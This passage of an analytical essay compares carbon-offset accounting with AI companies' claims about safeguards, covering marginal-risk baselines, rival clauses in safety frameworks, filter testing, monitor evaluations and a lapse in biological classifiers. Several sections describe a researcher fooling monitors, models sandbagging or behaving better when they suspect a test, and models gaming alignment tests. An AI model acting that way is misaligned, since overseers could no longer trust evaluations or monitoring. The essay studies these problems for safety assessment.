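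Salzman and Weisbach also concede that offsets need some test, because every forest and farm could claim to store carbon and worthless credits would otherwise flood the market. They prefer simple proxies to elaborate proof. For example, buyers could pay only for forests in regions where deforestation is a serious threat. The choice still matters because, according to VoxDev, newer markets under the Paris Agreement and in China and India use rules similar to those of the Clean Development Mechanism.

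### When a company would have added the safeguard anyway

A safeguard lowers a model's own risk even if the company would have added it anyway, just as a filter on a factory's chimney lowers the factory's pollution. A company that claims only that its model's residual risk is low therefore doesn't need to show that it wouldn't have added the safeguard anyway, as a test like the one for wind farms would require.

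The company's position is weaker if it claims that its safeguards have offset an increase in capability. In the earlier worked example, filters that stopped 90% of the harm left a residual risk of 0.10 from the old model but 0.50 from a successor with five times the gross risk. The figure of 0.10 already includes the filters' effect, so only measures the company has added since the old model can offset the increase.

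In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, Anthropic relies on much the same protections as for earlier models and concludes that the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons is "very low but not negligible". Reusing safeguards is legitimate here because the conclusion is about the level of risk. It is not evidence that safeguards had improved as fast as capabilities.

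The amount of harm that safeguards stop is also a poor measure of safety. In the example, the filters stop 0.9 units of harm from the old model and 4.5 from the new one, so they appear to achieve five times as much even though the remaining danger also grows fivefold. A similar problem arose in carbon markets, where factories could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making refrigerants. Earlier research that Calel and colleagues describe found that Chinese and Russian factories ran overtime to produce more of the gas, because the credits were worth much more than the refrigerant. AI companies have no such market, but a company that reports blocking more attacks could likewise have a more dangerous product.

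Additionality also matters when a company presents a measure as a concession. The American Carbon Registry, which certifies offsets, requires projects to go beyond what regulations already demand. Anthropic's Risk Reports would only partly pass that test. The company introduced them in February 2026 in the same rewrite that dropped its promise to pause, and GovAI thought they helped compensate for the loss. But GovAI noted that their contents looked broadly consistent with what companies are expected to provide in quarterly reports on catastrophic risk under a California law, SB 53. To the extent that the law would have required the information anyway, the reports were a smaller concession than they seemed. Anthropic's published reasoning for going ahead is a clearer addition, since GovAI knew of no other frontier company that provided this in a structured way.

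Pressure from customers works like the law in this respect. If a bank refuses to buy a model without monitoring, the monitoring still protects people, but the seller can't fairly ask for anything in return. However, rewarding only what goes beyond the law gives the people who earn the credits a reason to prefer weak laws, as Salzman and Weisbach point out for carbon.

### One model and three baselines

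The choice of baseline has a larger effect when a company measures the risk of the model itself. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines a company might use for marginal risk: human performance, the state of the world at some past date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. They think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, partly because it is easier than measuring absolute risk. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody has good data on their probability, but testers can compare two models on the same tasks.

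Suppose the risk from some danger, such as an engineered pathogen, is 4 units once a new model is on sale. The risk would be 1 unit without AI, because people could still learn from textbooks and colleagues. It would be 2 units if the company's previous model were the most dangerous one available, and 3.5 if a rival's current model were. The new model therefore adds 3, 2 or 0.5 units, depending on the baseline, and all three figures are correct. The 0.5 figure is the right one for deciding whether withholding the model today would make the world much safer, provided that the rival's model stays on sale. It can't be used to decide whether people are safe, because that depends on the total risk.

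Now suppose every developer releases a model if it adds no more than 0.5 units to the risk from the most dangerous model already on sale. Four developers release models in turn, starting from the rival model's risk of 3.5 units.

| Developer | Risk after release | Added compared with the most dangerous rival | Added compared with a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Second | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
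| Third | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

After n releases the risk is 3.5 + 0.5n, so seven releases double it to 7 without anyone breaking the rule. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each step looks too small to object to. A fixed ceiling of 5 would have stopped the fourth developer.

If the four developers instead release their models at the same time, each measuring against the rival's 3.5, the total risk depends on the kind of danger. An attacker who needs only one model may gain little from having four similar ones, so the risk might stay close to 4. Other dangers add up with each model. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and a second such model could double that probability. Harm from bad medical advice also grows with the number of people who receive it, even if a rival's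 model gives equally bad advice.

Companies often use their own earlier models as the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already assessed as very low. The card also reports no new concerning alignment properties. Relying on the earlier assessment saves work, but if Anthropic underestimated the risk from Fable 5, it has probably underestimated the risk from Opus 5 too.

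Anthropic ran only automated tests of Opus 4.8 for biological and chemical dangers, without expert attackers or trials with human participants, because an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was more capable. Opus 4.8 scored lower on most of the tests. But on one of the five criteria for evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it scored 0.457 against 0.088 for Mythos Preview, so the earlier model was not an upper limit in every respect.

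Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, warns of double counting. A company might withhold a model because it is too dangerous, then skip precautions on the next model because it is less dangerous than the withheld one. The baseline would then be a risk the public never faced. He doesn't think this happened with Opus 4.8, because he believes Anthropic had found Mythos acceptable except for its hacking abilities.

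### The clauses about rivals

At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would reach the threshold, because the scenario could still occur with the other model. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

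OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The requirement to be more protective guarantees little by itself, because if the other developer's safeguards stop 40% of the harm, safeguards that stop 45% would satisfy it. How much extra risk the policy allows depends mostly on how OpenAI interprets "meaningfully".

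Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

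The 2026 rewrite reversed this arrangement. As GovAI describes it, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish extra analysis if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

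Anthropic has also committed to more caution in two cases. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level of capability can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary.

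OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm the facts about its rivals before it relaxes any safeguards, so the safeguards stay in place while those facts are uncertain. Anthropic's promise to delay, by contrast, does not apply when the company is uncertain about its rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

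There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If attackers can already use an equally capable model with no filters, adding filters to a second model takes time and money and may protect hardly anyone. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally also supports such clauses, though the company says the situation it fears has not yet arisen. GovAI also prefers Anthropic's open statement of its limits to an absolute promise with an escape clause. A company that had to invoke the clause to release a model would have an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.

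The main argument against, which Williams and colleagues present in the same brief as the argument for, is that companies can't make the comparison reliably. Anthropic hadn't yet determined whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold when it released the model with stronger protections in May 2025. A rival's model is harder to assess, because the published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated and some of the safeguards may be secret. A company that overestimates the rival's capabilities, or underestimates its protections, will lower its own safeguards when it shouldn't.

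Even a perfect comparison of the two models would not show whether the total risk stays the same. For deliberate misuse, it stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, an attacker may know about only the more famous model, or lack the computing equipment to run an open one.

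They also compare AI with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. In their legal example, a worker develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without their mine, so the marginal harm from each mine is zero. But the mines together caused the disease, and courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

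### A fixed date and a moving threshold

A baseline set at a past date prevents the gradual climb in the example, because no later release can raise it. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for "net new" harm works this way. Anthropic measures help with new biological weapons against what a well-resourced team could do with the best AI models of 2023. A company still decides how much help is too much, and Anthropic changed its threshold in May 2026.

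Under the earlier wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert support, obtain and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model has to substitute for scarce human expertise. A well-resourced team must be able to use it to complete the whole project, from design to dissemination, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have needed.

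Anthropic said the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Opus 4.8, the company called it a clarification of what it had always intended, and said that its past arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. Those arguments cover only models below the old threshold, which leaves the difficult case of a model above the old threshold but below the new one, such as one that greatly speeds up a team that already has the experts it needs. Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how much Opus 4.8 might speed up such teams.

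Mowshowitz calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and says the change weakens the policy. He doubts that the lack of a world-class specialist is the only obstacle that matters, and thinks a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. He is right about the kind of help that counts, but the new threshold is not harder to cross in every respect. Anthropic lowered the level of damage required, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable with it.

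As Mowshowitz understands it, Opus 4.8 had not crossed the old threshold either. If so, the new wording made no difference to that model, but it could to a later one. For example, a model that halved the time an expert team needed, without replacing any of the experts, could reasonably be said to have crossed the old threshold but might fall short of the new one.

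## How much of a claimed reduction turns out to be real?

Researchers have compared the emission reductions that many carbon market projects claimed with the reductions they achieved. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of the most rigorous of these comparisons. Romm and colleagues cite it for the statistic that fewer than one credit in six was real.

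From a pool of about 46,000 studies, Probst and colleagues kept 65 that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land or households outside the scheme. Their headline figure comes from the 14 studies that evaluated projects eligible to sell credits, 2,346 projects in all. The other 51 covered similar work that earned no credits, such as giving families more efficient stoves. The researchers used these to understand why projects fall short, but left them out of the calculation.

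Probst and colleagues measured each project by its offset achievement ratio, the share of its credits that represented real reductions:

ratio = A × I / C, where I = B − (P + L)

C is the number of credits issued, and I is the reduction in tons, which equals baseline emissions, B, minus the project's own emissions, P, and any leakage, L. A is additionality, from 0 for none to 1 for full. The ratio of real reductions to credits is A × I / C. Suppose a project sells 100,000 credits. A fair baseline is 90,000 tons, the project emits 10,000 and another 10,000 leak elsewhere, so I is 70,000. If half of that reduction would have happened without the credits, the ratio is 35%. Together, the generous baseline and weak additionality invalidate nearly two thirds of the credits, though neither looks disastrous alone.

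Probst and colleagues estimated that less than 16% of the carbon credits from the projects they could assess represented real emissions reductions. Of 972 million credits, 812 million probably represented no reduction, a shortfall larger than Germany's annual emissions. (These rounded totals give a share slightly above 16%.) The results varied widely by project type.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
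|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | No detectable effect | Farms with credits looked no less profitable than farms without them |
| Improved forest management in the US | No detectable effect | Owners who already logged less than average joined the scheme |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overstated how much people used the stoves and how much fuel they saved |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial greenhouse gas | 16% | Plants produced more of the gas once they could earn credits for destroying it |
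| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Developers assumed that more forest would otherwise have disappeared than was likely |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% | Plants produced extra gas, though the increase was more moderate |

Probst and colleagues entered the two results of "no detectable effect" as zero, but a study can miss a small effect, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. The calculation also ignores trees that later burned and reductions that two parties both counted, and accounting for these would lower the shares. It covers only 19% of the credits issued worldwide. Researchers may have studied the most suspicious types first, though Probst and colleagues cite other work that found similar problems in types they could not include.

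Estimates for single projects are much less reliable than the averages. Two research teams independently assessed the same 26 forest projects. One concluded that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other 18.5%, but their scores for individual projects were only moderately correlated (0.4), so they often disagreed about which projects were better.

### Why the errors favour the seller

Most errors gave projects too many credits, partly because project developers have a good deal of freedom in choosing their data and assumptions. A few projects achieved more than they claimed, but too few for the errors to roughly cancel out across a large collection of credits, as random errors would.

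Suppose there are five defensible ways to estimate the carbon in a forest. Each has a typical error of 20%, is as likely to be too high as too low, and errs independently of the others. A developer who picks one at random will be right on average, but one who tries all five and reports the highest will overstate the carbon by about 23% on average. Probst and colleagues describe a study of 12 forest projects in which the developers' estimates of carbon per hectare were 23% to 30% above values from the scientific literature.

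Weak projects also have the most to gain from joining, a problem economists call adverse selection. American forest schemes often set the baseline at the region's average carbon per hectare for that type of forest. If the average is 100 tons, an owner whose forest already holds 120 can claim 20 credits per hectare without changing anything. An owner whose forest holds 80 would have to grow 20 more tons per hectare before earning the first credit, and so stays out. The baseline in this example is accurate for the region, but none of the credits issued represents a real reduction. In one study of 90 such projects, owners who joined had logged less than average for decades beforehand.

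Developers, auditors and registries all tend to gain from a high estimate. Buyers have little reason to object, even if they receive a sixth of what they paid for, because a company that buys carbon credits to meet a target needs the certificate, and a worthless credit counts towards the target as much as a good one. The people who live with the extra warming bear the loss, and they are not party to the sale.

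Claimed reductions are more accurate when someone can measure the result directly. HFC-23 destruction did best partly because factories have no commercial reason to do it unless somebody pays or compels them, so additionality is rarely in doubt. Among cookstove schemes, the one that meters stove or fuel use had the lowest risk of over-crediting. The others rely on infrequent surveys, where people may say what they think the developer wants to hear, or on laboratory ratings that may not hold in a real kitchen. In a randomised trial in India, 40% of the households that received an efficient stove also kept using the old one, and the new stoves had no statistically significant effect on wood use.

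Romm and colleagues judge the offset market as a whole more harshly. They find that the most widely used programmes still overestimate their effect, often by a factor of five to ten or more, and that many of the most popular types of project have "intractable quality problems". They also point to the poor record of past reforms. The Clean Development Mechanism had stricter oversight than any other offset programme of its time, yet a 2016 analysis for the European Commission found that 85% of the projects it examined were unlikely to deliver additional reductions of the size claimed. California designed its own programme to avoid the same faults, but researchers again found large-scale over-crediting.

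Romm and colleagues conclude that capturing gas from landfills, some kinds of cookstove project and some ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air avoid the worst problems with carbon credits. They would build rules around those few types and pay for forests and wind farms in other ways, without letting the payer claim to have cancelled its own emissions.

### Do the same pressures act on safeguards?

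AI developers also choose many of the assumptions behind their own estimates. They decide which attacks to try, how long to keep trying, and which answers count as dangerous.

An honest developer can overstate a reduction by reporting the best of several test results. Suppose a company builds ten versions of a filter, each of which really misses 5% of attacks, and tries each version on a separate batch of 200. On average a version will miss ten, but the best-looking one will typically miss only five or six, by luck. If the company picks that version and reports the same test, it will announce a miss rate of just under 3%. A company that knows about this problem can correct for it by testing the chosen version again on fresh attacks.

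Release decisions also favour overestimates, because a company that overestimates its safeguards will release the model, while one that underestimates them will probably keep working on them. Released safeguards will therefore be overestimated more often than underestimated, even if companies err equally in both directions before release. This resembles the forest owners' adverse selection, though nobody has measured the size of the effect in AI.

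Many people try to break the filters on a new AI model, some for pay and some for fun, whereas very few try to prove that a particular forest baseline is wrong. If they succeed in public, the company is embarrassed and may lose customers, so an inflated estimate can hurt an AI company in a way that it often doesn't hurt a seller of carbon credits. This pressure is strongest for public products and for failures that anyone can demonstrate on a screen. It is much weaker for the monitors that a company uses on its own internal models, because outsiders can't try to fool them.

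### What the tests can miss

Developers mostly test safeguards against misuse in three ways. The simplest is to run a classifier on a fixed collection of harmful and harmless requests, then count the harmful ones it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks. This test is inexpensive and repeatable, so a company can use it to compare successive versions. But real attackers also try requests outside the collection, and they change their approach when something fails.

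Even with a perfect collection, high effectiveness takes many tests to establish. If a filter misses a fraction m of attacks, the chance that it stops n of them in a row is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

A filter that misses 2% of attacks has about a 5% chance of stopping 149 in a row, so a company whose filter passes 149 tests without a miss can be fairly confident that it stops at least 98% of attacks of that kind. To be equally confident that the filter stops at least 99.9%, the figure the earlier example required when gross risk rose a hundredfold, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a miss. In both cases the tests have to be a random sample of the attacks the filter will face, and nobody knows before release what those will be.

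Red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker, deals with part of this problem because a red team can adapt. What the team finds depends on its skill and the hours it puts in. A failed search by three people over a week is weak evidence of what a thousand people might find in a year. Automated red-teaming allows far more attempts, but many of them may be variations on the same idea. In biology, testers may struggle to judge whether an alarming answer would help an attacker, since they can't safely try it.

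A company can also offer a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Bounties attract people with skills that the company's own staff may lack. However, someone who finds a valuable flaw may keep it or sell it, and a month with few reports could mean either that the safeguards are strong or that few people were looking. A bounty can prove that a weakness exists, but the company can't use it to estimate how often attackers will succeed, because it rarely knows how many people tried and gave up.

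These methods can also understate how well a safeguard works. Testers sometimes have advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks, such as knowledge of how the filters work or an account that the company won't ban for misuse. A safeguard that fails under those conditions might work quite well in practice. Because the bias can go in either direction, a miss rate is hard to interpret if it is published without the test conditions.

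Monitors that watch AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) are even harder to test. Before release, there are no real records of an agent causing the kind of harm the monitor is supposed to catch, so developers fabricate some. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

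A range that wide could decide whether a safeguard offsets a new model's added risk. In the earlier example, a model with a gross risk of 5 had to have a residual risk of no more than 0.10. If the share of harm remaining equaled the share of attacks missed, the residual risk would be 0.01 at the low end, a tenth of the limit, and 1.15 at the high end, more than eleven times the limit. The company could honestly report either figure. AISI doesn't accuse developers of choosing the method that makes their safeguards look better, but it describes showing that fabricated attacks resemble real ones as an unsolved problem. In a separate *Technical primer* (2026), it calls the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood".

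METR, the research group that reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, tried a more direct test by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a misbehaving model. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. An AI model usually plans in written reasoning that monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

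The exercise is unusually informative because the tester was an outsider with access to the real system. It also suggests that much of the monitors' effectiveness comes from the models writing their plans down. If later models can plan without doing so, the same monitors will be less effective. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitoring depends on are already weakening.

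### Right answers on weak evidence

METR has also reviewed the arguments in Anthropic's risk assessments. These reviews are the closest equivalent in AI to the studies that checked carbon credits after the fact. They differ from the carbon studies in that METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's ratings, while finding the evidence for some of them inadequate.

The clearest case is the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May, METR replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated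 answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

METR also had a more basic objection. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI might speed up research a great deal before then, and the speed-up could be dangerous by itself. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the report. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

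METR's criticism of this rating shows that a company can publish a confident rating on evidence that its reviewers consider too weak. It does not show that Anthropic had overestimated a safeguard, because the rating was about what the model could do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that the same model might undermine people's work, was more favorable. It found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though it asked for further analysis in places.

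In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues also found Anthropic's August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, so their agreement is hardly evidence that the safeguards work. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

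Fuller access did not remove the uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR found that much of the important evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't judge for themselves how well that evidence supports METR's conclusions.

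### When the model suspects a test

Some cookstove tests give misleading results because people cook differently when someone is watching. AI models can have a similar problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that detects signs of a test, such as an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave, may act differently than it would in real use.

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains two ways a model can distort test results when it recognises that it is being tested. It may do worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging and makes gross risk look smaller. It may also appear safer and more cooperative than it is, which makes misalignment look less likely. Because both errors make the model seem safer, running more tests of the same kind will not cancel them out.

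OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In OpenAI's o3 and newer models, reasoning about the model's own situation increased during training meant to improve capabilities, so developers may increase it unintentionally. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

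AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in a test. The share of cases in which this improved its behavior could be lower, because a model can consider the possibility and dismiss it, or suspect a test and behave as usual.

How much harm such suspicion does to the evidence depends on whether the model is equally suspicious in real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 2% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 4% of 2%, or 0.08%. If it is suspicious in only half of its real work, the true rate there will be 1%, which is 12.5 times the measured rate. But if it is suspicious in 96% of its real work too, the measured rate will be correct. In general, when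 a is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test:

true rate / measured rate = (1 − a in real use) / (1 − a in tests)

Developers need to report how often a model suspects it is being tested, both during evaluations and in real use. If the model is suspicious in both settings, that is reassuring, because its good behaviour in tests may carry over to real use. But this reassurance is fragile, because the good behaviour would depend on a belief that is usually false in real use, and the model might become better at telling the difference.

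Evaluation awareness matters less for the filters that block dangerous requests from users. A simple classifier scores the text it receives, so it should treat the same request the same way whether it comes from a tester or an attacker. Evaluation awareness mainly affects tests of dangerous abilities, which developers use to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and evidence about misalignment.

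Cookstove researchers got more accurate results by metering stoves in ordinary use. The AI equivalent is to observe what models do in real work, where there is no test for them to detect. Developers who monitor their own systems can do some of this, but only for behavior the monitors catch. Such monitoring can't replace testing before release, because the records don't exist until the model is in use.

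### Why AI has no figure like 16%

Nobody has gathered developers' claims about how much risk their AI safeguards remove and compared them with what the safeguards achieved, so there is no equivalent of the 16% figure for carbon projects. That figure can't be applied to AI safeguards, because it comes from particular kinds of project with particular faults.

Claimed reductions in AI risk are hard to check partly because of how companies phrase them. A carbon credit stands for a definite amount, one ton, so a researcher can later check whether the claim was true. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which she says has no settled methods of measurement. It is hard even to tell whether a model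 does well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them. When a company says that harm is "unlikely", nothing short of a catastrophe would clearly prove it wrong.

Researchers also lack a comparison group. Probst and colleagues could draw on studies that compared credited forests with similar forests outside the scheme, but nobody can do the same for a model and its safeguards. Catastrophes are also too rare for counting them to show whether safeguards work. One would expect a year without a catastrophe if the safeguards were excellent, but also if they were poor and no capable attacker had tried.

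One more modest comparison would be for a company to state before release what share of attacks it expects a filter to miss, and for an outside team to measure the actual share six months later. But the achievement ratio, which works for carbon projects, would be misleading here. The company in the earlier example, whose safeguards prevented 93% of the harm instead of 98%, would have a ratio of 93/98, or 95%. That is higher than the ratio for any type of carbon project in the table, even though the remaining risk was three and a half times what the company believed.

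## Are safeguards in force wherever and whenever they are counted?

A company that counts a filter at full strength assumes that it runs on all of the model's traffic and will keep running. Buyers of forest carbon credits similarly assume that the trees offsetting their emissions will survive for the centuries those emissions stay in the air, but a fire can destroy the trees within hours.

### California's reserve against fire

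California lets polluters cover part of their emissions with credits from forests across the continental United States and parts of coastal Alaska. State law requires the reductions to be permanent, which the California Air Resources Board takes to mean at least 100 years. Nobody can promise that a forest will stand that long, so each project puts some of its credits into a shared reserve called a buffer pool. When fire or disease kills trees, the board cancels one credit from the reserve for each ton of carbon dioxide lost. Buyers' credits remain valid as long as the reserve does not run out.

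Under the 2015 rules, a project contributes 2–4% of its credits to the buffer pool to cover wildfire, 3% for disease and insects, and 3% for other natural disasters such as storms and floods. It contributes another 1–9% for financial and management risks such as bankruptcy. Badgley and colleagues knew of no analysis that justified these percentages (*California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, 2022). The wildfire range is the same in upstate New York as in the arid West, and it does not account for a warming climate.

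By January 2022, projects had contributed 31 million credits, about 6 million of them to cover fire losses, and fires had damaged six projects. The regulator had cancelled 1.1 million credits for two of these projects but had not yet confirmed the losses at the other four, which burned in 2020 and 2021. Badgley and colleagues used fire maps and satellite data on tree deaths to estimate those losses at 4.6 to 5.7 million credits. In less than ten years, fire had used up an estimated 95–114% of the credits meant to cover a century of fires.

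The paper also covers sudden oak death, a disease that kills tanoak trees. Twenty projects held about 14.2 million tons of carbon dioxide in living tanoak. If half the tanoak died in only the projects with cooler climates, the loss would use up 82% of the credits set aside for all diseases and insects. If 80% died across all twenty projects, it would use up 159%. These are scenarios, and the regulator had not yet confirmed any loss from disease.

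The reserve is shared, so the regulator can use credits set aside against bankruptcy to cover fire losses, and new projects keep adding to it. Keith (2021), in *California ARB buffer mitigates current wildfire risk to forest carbon projects*, argued that the reserve's growth had covered the losses so far. But every new project also adds forest that can burn, and the reserve later shrank. Badgley (2024), in *California's shrinking buffer pool*, reported official figures showing that it lost more than 3.4 million credits in one quarter and 0.97 million in the next.

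### What a temporary ton is worth

Carbon that stays in a forest for only fifty years still does some good, because the world is cooler in the meantime. The economists Groom and Venmans (2022) treat temporary storage as a postponed emission and calculate its value as a share of a permanent reduction. For storage that starts now and is certain to end after T years, their formula comes down to:

value = 1 − exp(−(r − x)T)

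Here exp is the exponential function, r is the discount rate (how fast future harm loses weight in the calculation) and x is the rate at which the damage from an extra ton grows. For example, if r exceeds x by 1.2 percentage points, fifty years of storage is worth about 45% of permanent storage. A risk of failure lowers the value further. In a scenario with low global emissions, Groom and Venmans estimate that storage lasting at most fifty years, with a 0.5% chance of failing each year, is worth 40% of permanent storage, so a buyer would need 2.5 such credits to match one permanent ton.

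The exact figure is debatable, because under earlier methods fifty years of storage was worth anywhere from 0% to 90% as much as permanent storage, and people disagree about discount rates. But the approach is more honest than a 100-year guarantee backed by a reserve that may run out, because the buyer pays for the risk of reversal at the start.

A temporary safeguard can have value for the same reason. If a company keeps the weights of a dangerous model secure for three years before someone steals them, governments and vaccine makers get three years to prepare. But the arithmetic of carbon credits doesn't apply to safeguards. Tons of carbon dioxide are interchangeable, so a ton stored in Maine can make up for one lost in Oregon, and 2.5 short-lived credits can replace a permanent one. If someone uses a model to make a pathogen during a week when the filter is down, extra safety in another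 week or another product can't undo the outbreak.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 repeated an earlier estimate that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks for its biological classifiers would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Anthropic would count an outage of the output classifiers in which the model answered harmful questions as similar to such a day, though worse, and it expected such outages to be rare. When it published the report, the classifiers had already been off for nine months on one part of its traffic.

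### Eleven months without classifiers

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use the results in training. Anthropic gets many of these people through outside vendors. It first released models with classifiers that block biological weapons content in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated the 133 million exchanges mentioned earlier. According to The Next Web, which has published the fullest account, most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

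The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers could not have noticed the problem, because no flagged conversations from these platforms reached them.

The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even the least sophisticated attackers Anthropic planned for, people with basic technical training who wanted a known weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

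In February, Anthropic had listed the users it allowed to work without the classifiers: staff at a large life sciences company (up to 10,000 exemptions), government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. Anthropic reviewed these exemptions by hand or relied on the government's vetting. The contractors were not on the list, although they outnumbered all the listed users outside government by nearly five to one.

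Anthropic also had a test that could have revealed the gap. It regularly sent identical prompts to its models through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each, but the test left out the feedback platforms. Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring (checking traffic afterwards) because it had not found the results "actionable enough to prioritize".

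After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent through the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

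That is good evidence that nobody openly used the platforms to plan an attack, but weaker evidence that nobody took a red-teaming job as cover for planning one, which is the route Anthropic described. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time.

How reassuring short conversations are depends on how attackers work. Anthropic expects that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, but said in February that it was uncertain about this. Mowshowitz thinks a single conversation could help a lot if the attacker is stuck on a particular problem.

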